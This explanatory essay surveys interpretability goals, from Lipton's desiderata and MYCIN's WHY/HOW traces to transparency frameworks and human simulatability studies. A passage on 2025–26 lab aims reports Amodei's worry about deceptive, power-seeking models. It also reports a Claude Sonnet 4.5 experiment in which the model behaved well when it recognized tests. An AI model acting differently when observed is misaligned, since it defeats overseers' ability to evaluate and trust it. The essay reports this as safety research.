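# Trust, informativeness and transparency as goals of model interpretability

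## Why do people want models to be interpretable?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model or its outputs, though the field has no stricter definition that everyone accepts. People who ask for interpretable models usually say they want to be able to trust the model, learn more from it than just its answer, or see how it reached that answer. Researchers call these goals trust, informativeness and transparency. A model can meet one of these goals without meeting another. For example, a weather model with a long record of accurate forecasts may deserve trust from people who don't know how it works, while a short formula can give bad advice even though anyone can follow every step.

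### Models, predictions and explanations

A model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. Suppose a hospital has records of several thousand pneumonia patients, including each patient's age, blood pressure, other illnesses and outcome. A training procedure starts with a function that has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changes them gradually until the function's outputs are close to the recorded outcomes. The result is a trained model. When a doctor enters a new patient's record, the model returns a prediction, such as a 4 percent chance of death. Model outputs are called predictions even when they aren't about the future, so the label "malignant" on a scan is a prediction, as is the next word that a language model produces.

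Nobody writes the rule that a trained model uses to predict risk from a record. If the model has only a few parameters, a person can still work out the rule from their fitted values. But a large neural network, made of many layers of simple connected units (neurons), can have billions of parameters, and an engineer learns almost nothing from reading them one by one. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), contrasts this with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. When a language model summarizes a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, including Amodei's own company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

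Such a system is a black box, meaning that its user can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the workings. A model can be a black box to some people and not to others. Some models are opaque to outsiders because a company keeps the parameters secret. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, observe that even logistic regression, a simple statistical model that specialists find easy to read, may need further explanation for anyone else. They therefore define an explanation as the details and reasons that make a model's functioning clear to a given audience.

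Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that they come after the fact and need not describe how the model works. Examples include a heat map over the part of an image that most affected the label, a list of similar past cases, and a paragraph of text. Such explanations can read well and still be wrong about the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a game-playing system in which one model chooses the moves and a second model puts the strategy into words. The second model learned to imitate what human players had said about their own play. That training doesn't check whether the words match how the first model chose its moves.

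Such an explanation may lack faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what actually produced the answer. To test for this, researchers can switch off a component of the network that the explanation credits and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Fazl Barez, Tung-Yu Wu and collaborators, includes faithfulness among five standards for judging explanations. Another is whether people can understand and use them. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, treat these two standards as independent, since an account of a network can be accurate but of no use to the doctor who receives it.

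### Who asks for an explanation

When a bank screens loan applications with a model, the developer who trained the model wants to find its mistakes. The bank, as the deployer, has to satisfy a regulator that the model works as intended. The user is a loan officer who must decide whether to follow a given prediction. The applicant never uses the system but is affected by the result, and wants to know why the bank refused the loan and on what grounds to contest the refusal. *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on the subject, divides these groups more finely and adds auditors and the people whose data was used to train the model.

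According to Orgad and colleagues, developers want analysis down to single training examples, end users want a rationale in everyday terms, and policymakers and auditors want a summary of the whole system. A table showing that a bank refuses men and women at equal rates may satisfy an auditor, but it doesn't explain to an applicant why the bank refused them. A claim that a model is interpretable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom and for what purpose. The research literature does a poor job of specifying either. Molnar remarks that researchers who propose new methods, himself included, rarely discuss which goals the methods serve.

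### Lipton's mismatch argument

Lipton's paper remains the usual starting point because it addresses why anyone should want more from a model than accuracy. Developers normally score a trained model on a test set, which consists of examples kept out of training. Scoring requires only the model's predictions and the correct answers, so even an opaque model can be scored. Someone who has the score and still asks for an interpretation must want something the score doesn't measure. Lipton concludes that people demand interpretability because what the test measures differs from what matters to them once the model is in use.

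Sometimes the mismatch exists because a goal is hard to express as a number. A hiring model should find productive staff while acting ethically and lawfully, but nobody knows how to write ethics as a quantity to maximize. At other times, the model is used under different conditions from those in which the data was collected. The pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015 is a real example. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. The pattern was genuine, because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. Learning it would have improved the model's score on a test set from the same records. But if a hospital had used the predictions to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive. Molnar notes that the researchers caught the problem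 only because they had used an interpretable model.

Lipton sorts the things people hope to gain from interpretability into five, which he calls desiderata.

- Trust, in the sense closest to his argument, is confidence that a model will perform well on the real objectives in real conditions.
- Causality is the hope that the associations in a model point to causes, as the association between smoking and lung cancer did. Training itself guarantees nothing beyond correlation.
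- Transferability means that a model goes on working when circumstances change, which the pneumonia model would not have done.
- Informativeness means that a model gives a human decision-maker useful information, through its output or through something added to it.
- Fair and ethical decision-making is a worry about, for example, the scores that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Their accuracy offers little assurance that they do not discriminate by race.

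The argument is a convincing account of why people ask for interpretability, but a weaker case for giving it to them. Accuracy leaves something out, but an explanation won't necessarily supply it. Lipton himself suggests richer measures of performance, which would narrow the mismatch without explaining anything. For example, a bank worried about unequal treatment can compare refusal rates across groups. The case for interpretability is strongest where nobody knew beforehand what to measure, as with the asthma pattern.

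Transparency is not one of Lipton's five goals. He treats it as a property that a model may have as a whole, in its parts or in its training procedure, and that may or may not serve those goals. Post-hoc explanation is the alternative way to pursue them. He warns that transparency can also work against them. Transparent models might gain doctors' trust in the short term but hold back health care in the long term if opaque models would have predicted better.

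Many later writers treat transparency as an end rather than a means. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, collects definitions of explainable AI, the research field that grew up around these demands. According to one, it is "imperative to create AI models that are transparent", and a model is transparent if its user receives an explanation of why it gave a certain output. Lipton would have classed most such explanations as post-hoc, and they are much easier to provide than transparency in his sense.

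### How often people named each goal

Two reviews from 2019 show what people said they wanted from interpretable models at the time. Both predate the spread of chatbots, so they are best read as history. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues covered roughly 400 contributions to explainable AI and listed the works that pursued each of nine goals. A work can appear under several goals.

| Goal | Meaning | Works listed |
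|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Information about the problem or about relations inside the model | 111 |
| Transferability | Reuse of the model, or of what it learned, elsewhere | 50 |
| Accessibility | A part for non-experts in developing the model | 31 |
| Confidence | Robustness and stability | 15 |
| Fairness | Detection of bias and unfair use | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Confidence that the model will act as intended | 9 |
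| Interactivity | Users' ability to adjust the model | 8 |
| Causality | Clues to cause and effect | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | Knowledge of what private data the model has stored | 1 |

Relatively few of the works in the table name trustworthiness as a goal, although Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report that several authors regard it as the primary aim of interpretability. The high count for informativeness overstates how distinct a goal it is. In most of the works in that row, the goal was information about a model's inner relations, which many people would call transparency. These works include nearly all the methods that reduce a complicated model to a few simple rules. Transparency has no row of its own because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, like Lipton, class it as a property of models.

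Policy documents gave nearly the opposite picture. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed AI ethics guidelines from around the world and found 84 documents, of which companies and government agencies issued the most. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 documents, while justice and fairness appeared in 68 and trust in 28. No principle appeared in all of them.

The figure of 73 is also imprecise, because Jobin and colleagues counted a document under transparency if it mentioned explainability, interpretability, communication or disclosure. A company that promised to tell customers when it was using AI could count alongside one that promised to explain each decision. Most of the guidelines presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, and some as a way to foster trust, but they seldom treated it as valuable for its own sake. These reasons fit Lipton's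 view of transparency as a means, even though transparency had moved to the top of the list.

### What researchers and laboratories say in 2025 and 2026

People still cite trust, informativeness and transparency as goals of interpretability, but these are no longer the first reasons given, at least under those names. AI companies now talk mostly about finding problems in a model before it does damage.

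Amodei's April 2025 essay gives the fullest account of why people want interpretable models. Its main concern is that training might produce models that deceive people or seek power, and that such models would be hard to catch from the outside because they could deceive observers. Amodei wants something like a brain scan for models, and sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Interpretability could also help block users' attempts to get around a model's safeguards, set limits on errors where a few mistakes could be very harmful, and meet legal requirements to explain decisions such as mortgage assessments. Amodei also makes a business case, expecting customers in some industries to pay for explanations. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a similar but shorter list, starting with better oversight and early warning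 of unsafe behavior.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team revised its aims late in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team has stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, partly because progress was disappointing, and now picks concrete safety problems on which it can measure success. Its leading example comes from Anthropic, whose existing tests had unexpectedly found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and behaved well when it did. Researchers found a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, subtracted it, and ran the tests again. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. According to the DeepMind team, the researchers understood the model very incompletely, but well enough for this purpose.

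That experiment gave its audience a reason to trust the model less, which roughly fits what trust now means as a stated goal. Orgad and colleagues name "better-calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is, as one benefit among several, alongside improved performance and safety. They propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. The field does not yet fully meet that standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

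Informativeness has kept more of its old meaning, mainly in science. Amodei complains that AI systems predict DNA and protein data well without giving biologists much insight. *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes the work of Been Kim at Google DeepMind, who has turned from explaining networks to passing some of their knowledge on to people. Kim had chess grandmasters study positions that illustrated concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human. Their scores on the puzzles improved, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas, although it is hard to judge how much. The same article quotes the physicist Mario Krenn, who expects computers to produce solutions in physics that no physicist understands and finds this unacceptable.

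Transparency is now discussed mainly as a requirement in particular fields. *On optimism for interpretability*, by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, mentions medical diagnosis and financial decisions as uses where transparency matters. Barez, Wu and collaborators also treat transparency as a means to an end in their survey. According to the University of Oxford's *survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer*, they stress that understanding a model does not by itself solve the problems of AI safety.

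Researchers also disagree about how opaque models still are. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that earlier researchers, Cammarata included, misread the evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled, and that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Newsroom America (2026) collected the replies in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's workings. The two sides are partly measuring different things. To understand how a network reached a particular answer, a person must know what its neurons respond to and also follow how its parts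 combined to produce that answer.

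## What does it mean for a solution to be transparent?

A solution is transparent when its user can follow, in order, the steps the system took from the inputs to the answer. This definition applies to a single answer, such as one patient's diagnosis or one applicant's loan decision. Most definitions in the research literature apply to a whole model, but a person can sometimes follow the steps to one answer even when nobody could follow the full model.

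The demand for retracing is especially clear in medicine. In *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017) expected the European Union's forthcoming data protection regulation to make black boxes difficult to use in business. They wanted a system's results to be "re-traceable on demand", though they did not think it had to explain everything all the time. If a machine advises a doctor, or even overrules one, the doctor must be able to retrace how it reached its decision. They thought this would also help in teaching, in research and in court.

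Holzinger and colleagues admit that human experts often cannot explain their own decisions, and sometimes don't want to. The demand therefore sets a standard for machines that many doctors would fail. That seems defensible, because engineers can record every step a program takes, which nobody can do for a doctor's brain. But the builders of medical programs had found some forty years earlier that a complete recording may be of little use to the person who asked for it.

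### How expert systems showed their steps

Early AI programs worked by logical inference on symbols that people could read, so a programmer could have them print their inferences. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections, is the best-known case. Its knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules that medical experts had supplied. Such programs became known as expert systems.

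*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1984) reproduces part of a consultation with MYCIN. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. The program displays its reason for the question, which is that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It then lists the facts already established, including the organism's rod shape and its reaction to a laboratory stain, and prints Rule 37. Under that rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on a scale that ends at 1) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, the program displays the reason for determining the category, which is to identify the organism.

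The command HOW works in the other direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, the program cites Rule 27. When the doctor asks how it established the result of the stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question where the doctor entered that result.

MYCIN could do this because it recorded each consultation in a history tree as it went along. Each entry listed a goal, such as identifying the organism, along with the rules the program had tried and whether each had succeeded. If a rule had failed, the entry showed which condition had caused the failure. If a rule depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a new goal one level down. The doctor could move up the tree with WHY and down it with HOW. This comes close to pure retracing, since the steps on the screen were the ones the program had taken.

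### Swartout's objection

William Swartout had built a similar facility for the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that helped doctors set doses of digitalis. The drug strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout lists what was wrong with the explanations.

One trace concerns a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition that makes people more sensitive to the drug. According to the trace, the program added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to a third list. The program needed the three list changes to record why it had made a reduction, but a doctor would never think of them as steps. Readers have to guess the medically important fact, that the patient will get a lower dose, from the name of a variable.

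Better wording would not fix Swartout's main complaint, that a trace can show what a program did without showing why it was reasonable. For example, the digitalis advisor multiplies the dose by 0.75 for patients with too much calcium in the blood, because high calcium and digitalis can both push the heart into a dangerous rhythm. The programmer had to know this reason to write the rule, but the program runs without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

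Users did ask for such reasons. When medical students and fellows tried the advisor in 1979, one asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout, who was sitting in, had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

Swartout's remedy was a system called XPLAIN, which wrote the advisor's code itself. It broke the goal of administering digitalis into smaller goals until it reached operations that a computer could carry out. In doing so, it used medical facts and general principles, such as giving less of a drug to a patient with a condition that makes the drug's harmful effects worse. XPLAIN kept a record of this process, so a doctor who questioned a step could see the principle behind it. People had to write the principles down beforehand. A model that has learned from examples has no such record, because nobody chose its parameters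 for a reason.

In 2005, Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt turned Swartout's complaint into a general distinction between transparency, a system's ability to explain how it reached an answer, and justification, its ability to explain why the answer is a good one. Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt (2008) restate this distinction in *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner*. They add that justification is often preferable, and that showing people the bare reasoning trace can be counterproductive.

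Their own program, CREEK, recognizes situations on a hospital ward by comparing them with earlier ones. To be transparent, it shows the features that connect a new situation to an old one, such as the same nurse and nearly the same time of day. To get a justification, a user can ask why 10:02 and 10:40 count as nearly the same, and learn that CREEK rates them 95 percent similar because the recorded times run from 09:50 to 16:10. This justification is rather thin, since it is just another calculation and doesn't explain why closeness in time should matter on a ward.

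Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that describing how a system reached its output does not show that the output is legitimate. Showing legitimacy requires connecting the system's behavior to a defensible goal or principle. Retracing a decision is a matter of transparency rather than justification, so the people affected can retrace it perfectly and still have good reason to object.

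### Lipton's three levels

MYCIN's rules were readable because people had written them. For models that learn from data, Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a person might understand how a model works.

The strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which applies to the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation needed for a prediction in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton thinks human patience is limited enough that people would disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that no type of model is inherently transparent. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, is hard to follow if it has thousands of inputs, and a small neural network could be easier. Researchers have since tested how well people do such calculations,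 with mixed results for models usually considered simple.

Simulatability can mean that a person can take in a whole model at once, or only that they can work through a single prediction in a reasonable time. A decision tree can meet the second standard without meeting the first. Each answer to a yes-or-no question in the tree determines the next question, so a tree with 20 questions on the way to every prediction can have more than a million endpoints (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). That is too many for a person to take in, though they can still follow the route to a single prediction in a few minutes.

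A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp. For example, a branch of a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model fails this test if its inputs are anonymous or if engineers have transformed them beyond recognition. Lipton also warns against reading too much into parts that look meaningful. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Frail people are more likely to get vaccinated, so if the model has no other information about frailty, vaccination serves as a proxy for it and appears to raise the risk.

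Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, we can prove that training will converge to a single solution, even on unseen data, provided no input variable is an exact linear combination of the others. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep learning in 2016. Its methods worked well, but no one could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. He also notes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

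### Creel's three forms

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) starts from the needs of scientists. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register about 600 million particle collisions a second, and algorithms discard all but 100 of them. Physicists were considering using deep learning to make this selection faster, but nobody could then reconstruct why the system had kept one collision and discarded another. A mistake could also destroy the data needed to detect it. Creel argues that "transparency" covers three kinds of knowledge about such a system, and that a person can have any one of them without the others.

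Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Programmers can lose it even in software they wrote themselves. For example, teams working on climate models add modules for clouds, sea ice or vegetation over the years, then add patches to make the modules work together. The patches have no basis in climate theory, and after enough of them the model may no longer follow the algorithm in its documentation.

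Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same mathematical model through two standard software packages. Comparing the results uncovered coding errors that the field had not known about. Everyone involved already knew the equations, but that had not helped them find the errors.

Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment on balloon-borne telescopes that measure radiation left over from the early universe. Someone who examined only the algorithm and the code would not discover this. They could also miss bad input data. Creel's example is the scores that courts use to predict reoffending, which often rely on arrest records that reflect racial bias in policing.

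Creel criticizes defining transparency solely as the ability to retrace a computation's steps. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for someone to examine each step. Creel replies that checking a long program this way could take more than a human lifetime, and even a person who finished might not understand how the steps worked together. Lipton's simulatability avoids the problem of time by requiring that the calculation be reasonably short, but following one input to its output shows a person only one path, which may be the simplest. If a huge program stops immediately with an error message, anyone can trace that path, but this doesn't make the program transparent.

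This is a good objection to calling a model transparent just because someone has retraced one of its answers, but not to calling the answer itself transparent. Creel accepts that a model's transparency and an answer's transparency are separate, and insists only that one cannot substitute for the other. A scientist who relies on a model for thousands of results needs to know about the model, while a patient usually wants to know about one result.

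### Which kinds of transparency retracing requires

The six notions come apart when the aim is only to retrace a single answer.

| Notion | What a person must know or be able to do | Is it necessary for retracing one answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Work through the model's calculations in reasonable time | Only for the path to that answer |
| Decomposability | Understand what each input, parameter and calculation means | Not for checking the steps, but for making sense of them |
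| Algorithmic transparency | Understand the training procedure | No |
| Functional transparency | Know the rules that the whole system follows | Only the rules that applied to that answer |
| Structural transparency | Know how the code carries out the rules | Only for the code that ran |
| Run transparency | Know what happened on this occasion | Yes |

Run transparency is the only kind that retracing requires, but decomposability matters almost as much in practice. Creel points out that someone with the parameters of a smaller neural network could trace how thousands of neurons responded to an image and arrive at the same label as the network. They still wouldn't know why the network had classified the image correctly or how much any neuron had contributed. Hardly anyone would have a use for such a trace, even though it would be complete and correct.

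### Transparency as answerability

In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (October 2026) argue that transparency is a relation between a system and someone's questions. On this view, it makes no sense to call a system transparent without saying to whom.

They define a role by the questions a person in that role legitimately needs answered, what the person knows about how the process works, and which records of actual cases the person can see. A question is settled if the available information is compatible with only one possible answer. A system is transparent to a role if the person's knowledge of the process settles every question about its structure and the accessible records settle every question about particular cases. "What criteria was I assessed against?" is a question about structure, while "What happened in my assessment?" is about a particular case,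 and nobody can answer it from a general description of the system. Retracing answers questions about particular cases.

Brännström and colleagues tested the definition on a municipality that was considering buying an AI recruitment tool. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. After more than ten hours of interviews with staff and the vendor, the researchers mapped how information moved through the hiring process. They listed questions for five roles, from the candidate to the person who hears appeals, and judged which questions had answers under three ways of using the tool.

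The results for the same tool depended on how the municipality used it. If the tool only handled applications and basic requirements, recruiters could still determine whether a candidate met the criteria. If its ranking replaced their own scoring of CVs, they could determine this only in part. If the ranking also decided who got an interview, they could not determine it for candidates below the cutoff, because no human would assess them.

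Some questions became easier to answer with AI. Before it was introduced, the personnel manager could not tell from the records how a hiring decision had been made, because the selection meetings had left only personal notes and rough scores. Replacing part of the process with software made the question partly answerable. The map also revealed that outsourced human evaluators were scoring a minority of the candidates. The tool's output did not show this, and recruiters had no way to tell which candidates these were. After the assessment, the municipality began to log its informal decisions, and the vendor had to disclose which scores came from people.

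This is a single case, the researchers judged which questions were answerable, and Brännström co-owns the firm that carried out the assessment. But the two repairs suggest that the method can find real gaps. By design, the definition doesn't require that the person understand the answer, so a system could count as transparent to an applicant who can't understand anything it tells them. The definition also takes the list of legitimate questions as given, so an organization could make almost any system count as transparent by keeping its list short.

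One result of their formal analysis also applies directly to retracing. Suppose a person can see several steps between an input and an outcome, but a hidden step also connects the two. The visible steps may have produced the outcome, or the hidden one may have overridden them. Brännström and colleagues conclude that the person then has no grounds for treating the visible steps as the explanation, however many there are.

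### A loan decision, retraced

A small invented example makes these differences easier to see. A bank scores loan applicants with the formula

score = 20 + 3 × (years in current job) − 5 × (late payments) + 10 (if the applicant owns a home)

and approves anyone who scores at least 40. One applicant has been in the same job for 6 years, has made 2 late payments and doesn't own a home. The score is 20 + 18 − 10 + 0 = 28, so the bank refuses the loan.

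With the formula and the three facts, the applicant can retrace this decision in less than a minute and catch any mistake, such as the bank recording a late payment that never happened. The applicant can also work out what would have changed the result. Either a clean payment record or owning a home would have raised the score to 38, which is still too low. Both together would have raised it to 48. With the payments and housing unchanged, the applicant would have needed 10 years in the job to reach 40.

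The calculation doesn't show why a late payment lowers the score by 5 points, or why the bank sets the cutoff at 40. To justify these choices, the bank would need to produce evidence about who repays loans and defend its view of how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose the formula has 500 inputs instead of three, each as easy to understand as the number of late payments. Every step still has a meaning, so the model remains decomposable. But 500 multiplications and 500 additions at ten seconds each would take nearly three hours, and few people would finish with any sense of the whole. An auditor might consider that reasonable, but an applicant probably would not. If most of the inputs are yes-or-no questions and only a dozen apply to this applicant, though, the other terms are zero and someone could work out this answer quickly. The bank could then offer a transparent solution even though the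 model as a whole is not simulatable.

The opposite problem arises if the bank keeps three inputs but calculates each from a mix of dozens of facts about the customer, and labels them A, B and C. The formula becomes 20 + 3A − 5B + 10C. An applicant with A = 6, B = 2 and C = 0 again scores 28. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the applicant can't tell whether the bank has its facts right, or what to do differently before applying again. If retracing a decision only meant reproducing the score, this decision would be as transparent as the original one, even though it gives the applicant almost nothing to use.

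Even a short formula with clear inputs can depend on chance in training. Suppose the bank's training procedure starts from random numbers and may produce different weights each time, all of which fit the bank's records about equally well. One run produces the formula above. Another produces 4 points for each year in the job, minus 2 for each late payment and 12 for a home. Under the second formula, the same applicant scores 20 + 24 − 4 = 40 and gets the loan. The applicant can still retrace every step of the refusal, but would surely want to know that the outcome depended on which run the bank happened to keep. Retracing the steps doesn't reveal this, because the chance event happened before the applicant applied. Finding it requires knowledge of the training procedure, which is Lipton's third level.

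The machine may also have done something other than what the formula prescribes. A computer stores the number 28 as a row of ones and zeros (011100), and if the first digit flips, the number becomes 60 (111100). The bank would then approve the loan, while an auditor who redid the sum would get 28 and a refusal. Such faults are rare, but a similar mismatch could arise in a more ordinary way. If the bank also runs an undisclosed fraud check that can reject an applicant by itself, an applicant who works through the formula is retracing a calculation that may have played no part in the decision.

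### What a claim of transparency must specify

A bank that advertises transparent lending could mean that it has published its training procedure or its formula, or that it gives each applicant the calculation for their own case, so it should say which steps it means. The steps behind a refusal may start with collecting old loan records and end with an employee who could have overruled the score. The recruitment study shows how much can happen outside the software.

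The level of detail is a separate choice. *Explanation* (1980), a draft chapter about TEIRESIAS, the program that produced explanations of MYCIN's behavior, sets out three conditions under which a replay of a program's steps can serve as an explanation. The steps must be detailed enough to understand. A chess program that reports only that it "picked the best choice" leaves out how it chose. The steps must also be general enough to mean something to the reader, which rules out a list of the processor's internal operations. And they must be complete enough to account for everything the program did. The chapter adds that some programs may have no suitable level. Replaying the arithmetic in an electrical calculation would teach little physics, and a diagnosis based on probability formulas may not be anything a doctor would recognize as reasoning. Modern neural networks consist almost entirely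 of arithmetic, so this reservation now applies to most of the field.

As with any claim of interpretability, the bank must also say which audience it has in mind. When a list contains the wrong entry, a programmer wants to see the bookkeeping steps that would have puzzled Swartout's doctors.

Finally, anyone who claims that a system is transparent must specify whether the steps shown are the ones the system took. Creel discusses LIME, a widely used method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the black box's behavior on similar inputs. For a diagnosis of flu, it might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. The original system never produced such a list, but Creel still counts this as a form of functional transparency because the list shows which features mattered to the decision. Holzinger and colleagues also describe methods like LIME as making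 a decision reproducible on demand. Such a list can be useful, but it does not let anyone retrace the decision, because it comes from a second model built to resemble the first. The reasoning that language models write out before they answer may likewise differ from the steps that produced the answer.

According to the chapter, the builders of TEIRESIAS were tempted to "dress things up just a bit" and hide the less impressive parts of MYCIN's behavior, but they chose accuracy over comprehensibility whenever the two conflicted. For example, MYCIN's first eight or nine questions came from a start-up routine that worked differently from the rest of the program. A doctor who asked about one of them could see operations that made no sense without a long explanation of programming, and the designers left these visible.

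## Can people retrace the steps of models that are called transparent?

Most people can follow a short decision tree to its answer, but many go wrong on a weighted sum, even with a worksheet that shows what to multiply and add. Researchers have tested this ability, which Lipton called simulatability, by giving people a model and an input and asking them to work out the output. In one series of experiments, people who could see a model's workings made no better use of its predictions and were often worse at noticing a serious mistake.

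### Running a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high school education. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network with three units per layer, in random order. The tree was shown as a flow chart. For the logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by a printed weight, adding the results and putting the total into a formula that they could type into a search engine. The model's answer was yes if the result was 0.5 or more, and otherwise no. The network required the same kind of worksheet for every unit, with one page per layer.

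Participants then answered a "what if" question, in which one input changed slightly and they had to give the new answer. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Half of the correct answers were yes, and the change reversed the answer half the time, so guessing would score 50 percent on either question. Slack and colleagues analyzed responses from the 930 participants who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

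| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on "what if" | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Participants clearly beat chance on every question except "what if" for the neural network. Slack and colleagues call a model locally interpretable if people can do both tasks, so the tree and the logistic regression met this definition but the network did not.

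That agrees with common opinion in the field, but a group can beat chance even if most of its members can't work out the answer. If everyone who couldn't work out the first answer guessed, and half of them guessed right, then only about 54 percent of participants worked out the tree's answer, 27 percent the logistic regression's and 20 percent the network's. This correction is rough, because people also make slips in calculations they understand. Still, it is hard to say that people in general can simulate logistic regression, which researchers usually count among the interpretable models. Participants did better with it than with the network on the first question, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

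A participant can also get a yes-or-no answer right despite making a mistake in the steps. In the worksheets, the final result is above 0.5 whenever the total is positive, so a multiplication error changes the answer only if it changes the total's sign.

A person may learn little from following the arithmetic alone, as one of the network questions shows. The inputs were a = −85 and b = −17. The first unit multiplied a by −2.42 and b by 0, then added the results and 0.84 to get 206.54. The other two units in that layer gave 16.42 and −112.91. The network replaces negative totals with zero, so the next three units received 206.54, 16.42 and 0. Their totals were all negative (−0.83, −221.19 and −85.06), so the last step received only zeros and gave −4.78, which meant no.

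The "what if" question then changed a to −89. This slightly lowers the two large negative totals, and the third doesn't depend on the inputs, so the last step still receives zeros and the answer is still no. Anyone who understood the network could see this from the finished worksheet without doing a new sum. Across all the network questions of this type, participants did no better than chance.

### Counting the operations

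Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure to predict how hard a model is to run by hand. They counted the operations a computer performs to get from a given input to the output. In a decision tree, each branch takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the value with a threshold.

Their example is a tree with two inputs. With a = −80 and b = 200, the path ends after 5 branches and takes 17 operations. With a = −64 and b = 115, it runs through 10 branches and takes 32 operations, almost twice as many. Each branch takes three operations, and the other two presumably come from the endpoint, where the program looks up one more value and finds that the path is over. In this count, logistic regression and neural networks put every input through the same calculations, so the number of operations doesn't vary.

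Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The other two models covered a narrower range of operation counts, and some participants may not have understood the task, so the study could have missed a real drop in accuracy for those models.

People consistently failed on the largest networks, which led Slack and colleagues to suggest that people struggle with more than about 100 operations. This figure is little more than a guess, because no tree or logistic regression in the study required that many operations, and the failures may have been due to the type of model instead. The total also counts a comparison and a multiplication of decimals as one operation each, although the multiplication is much harder for a person.

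### Longer rules and slower answers

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the complexity of one kind of model, the decision set. A decision set is a list of separate if-then rules, so the reader looks for the rule that applies and can ignore the rest. Participants used the rules to choose meals or medicines for aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew. Under one rule, an alien wanted dairy or vegetables if it was calm, or if it was grumpy and the weather was rainy. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble ones a machine might learn.

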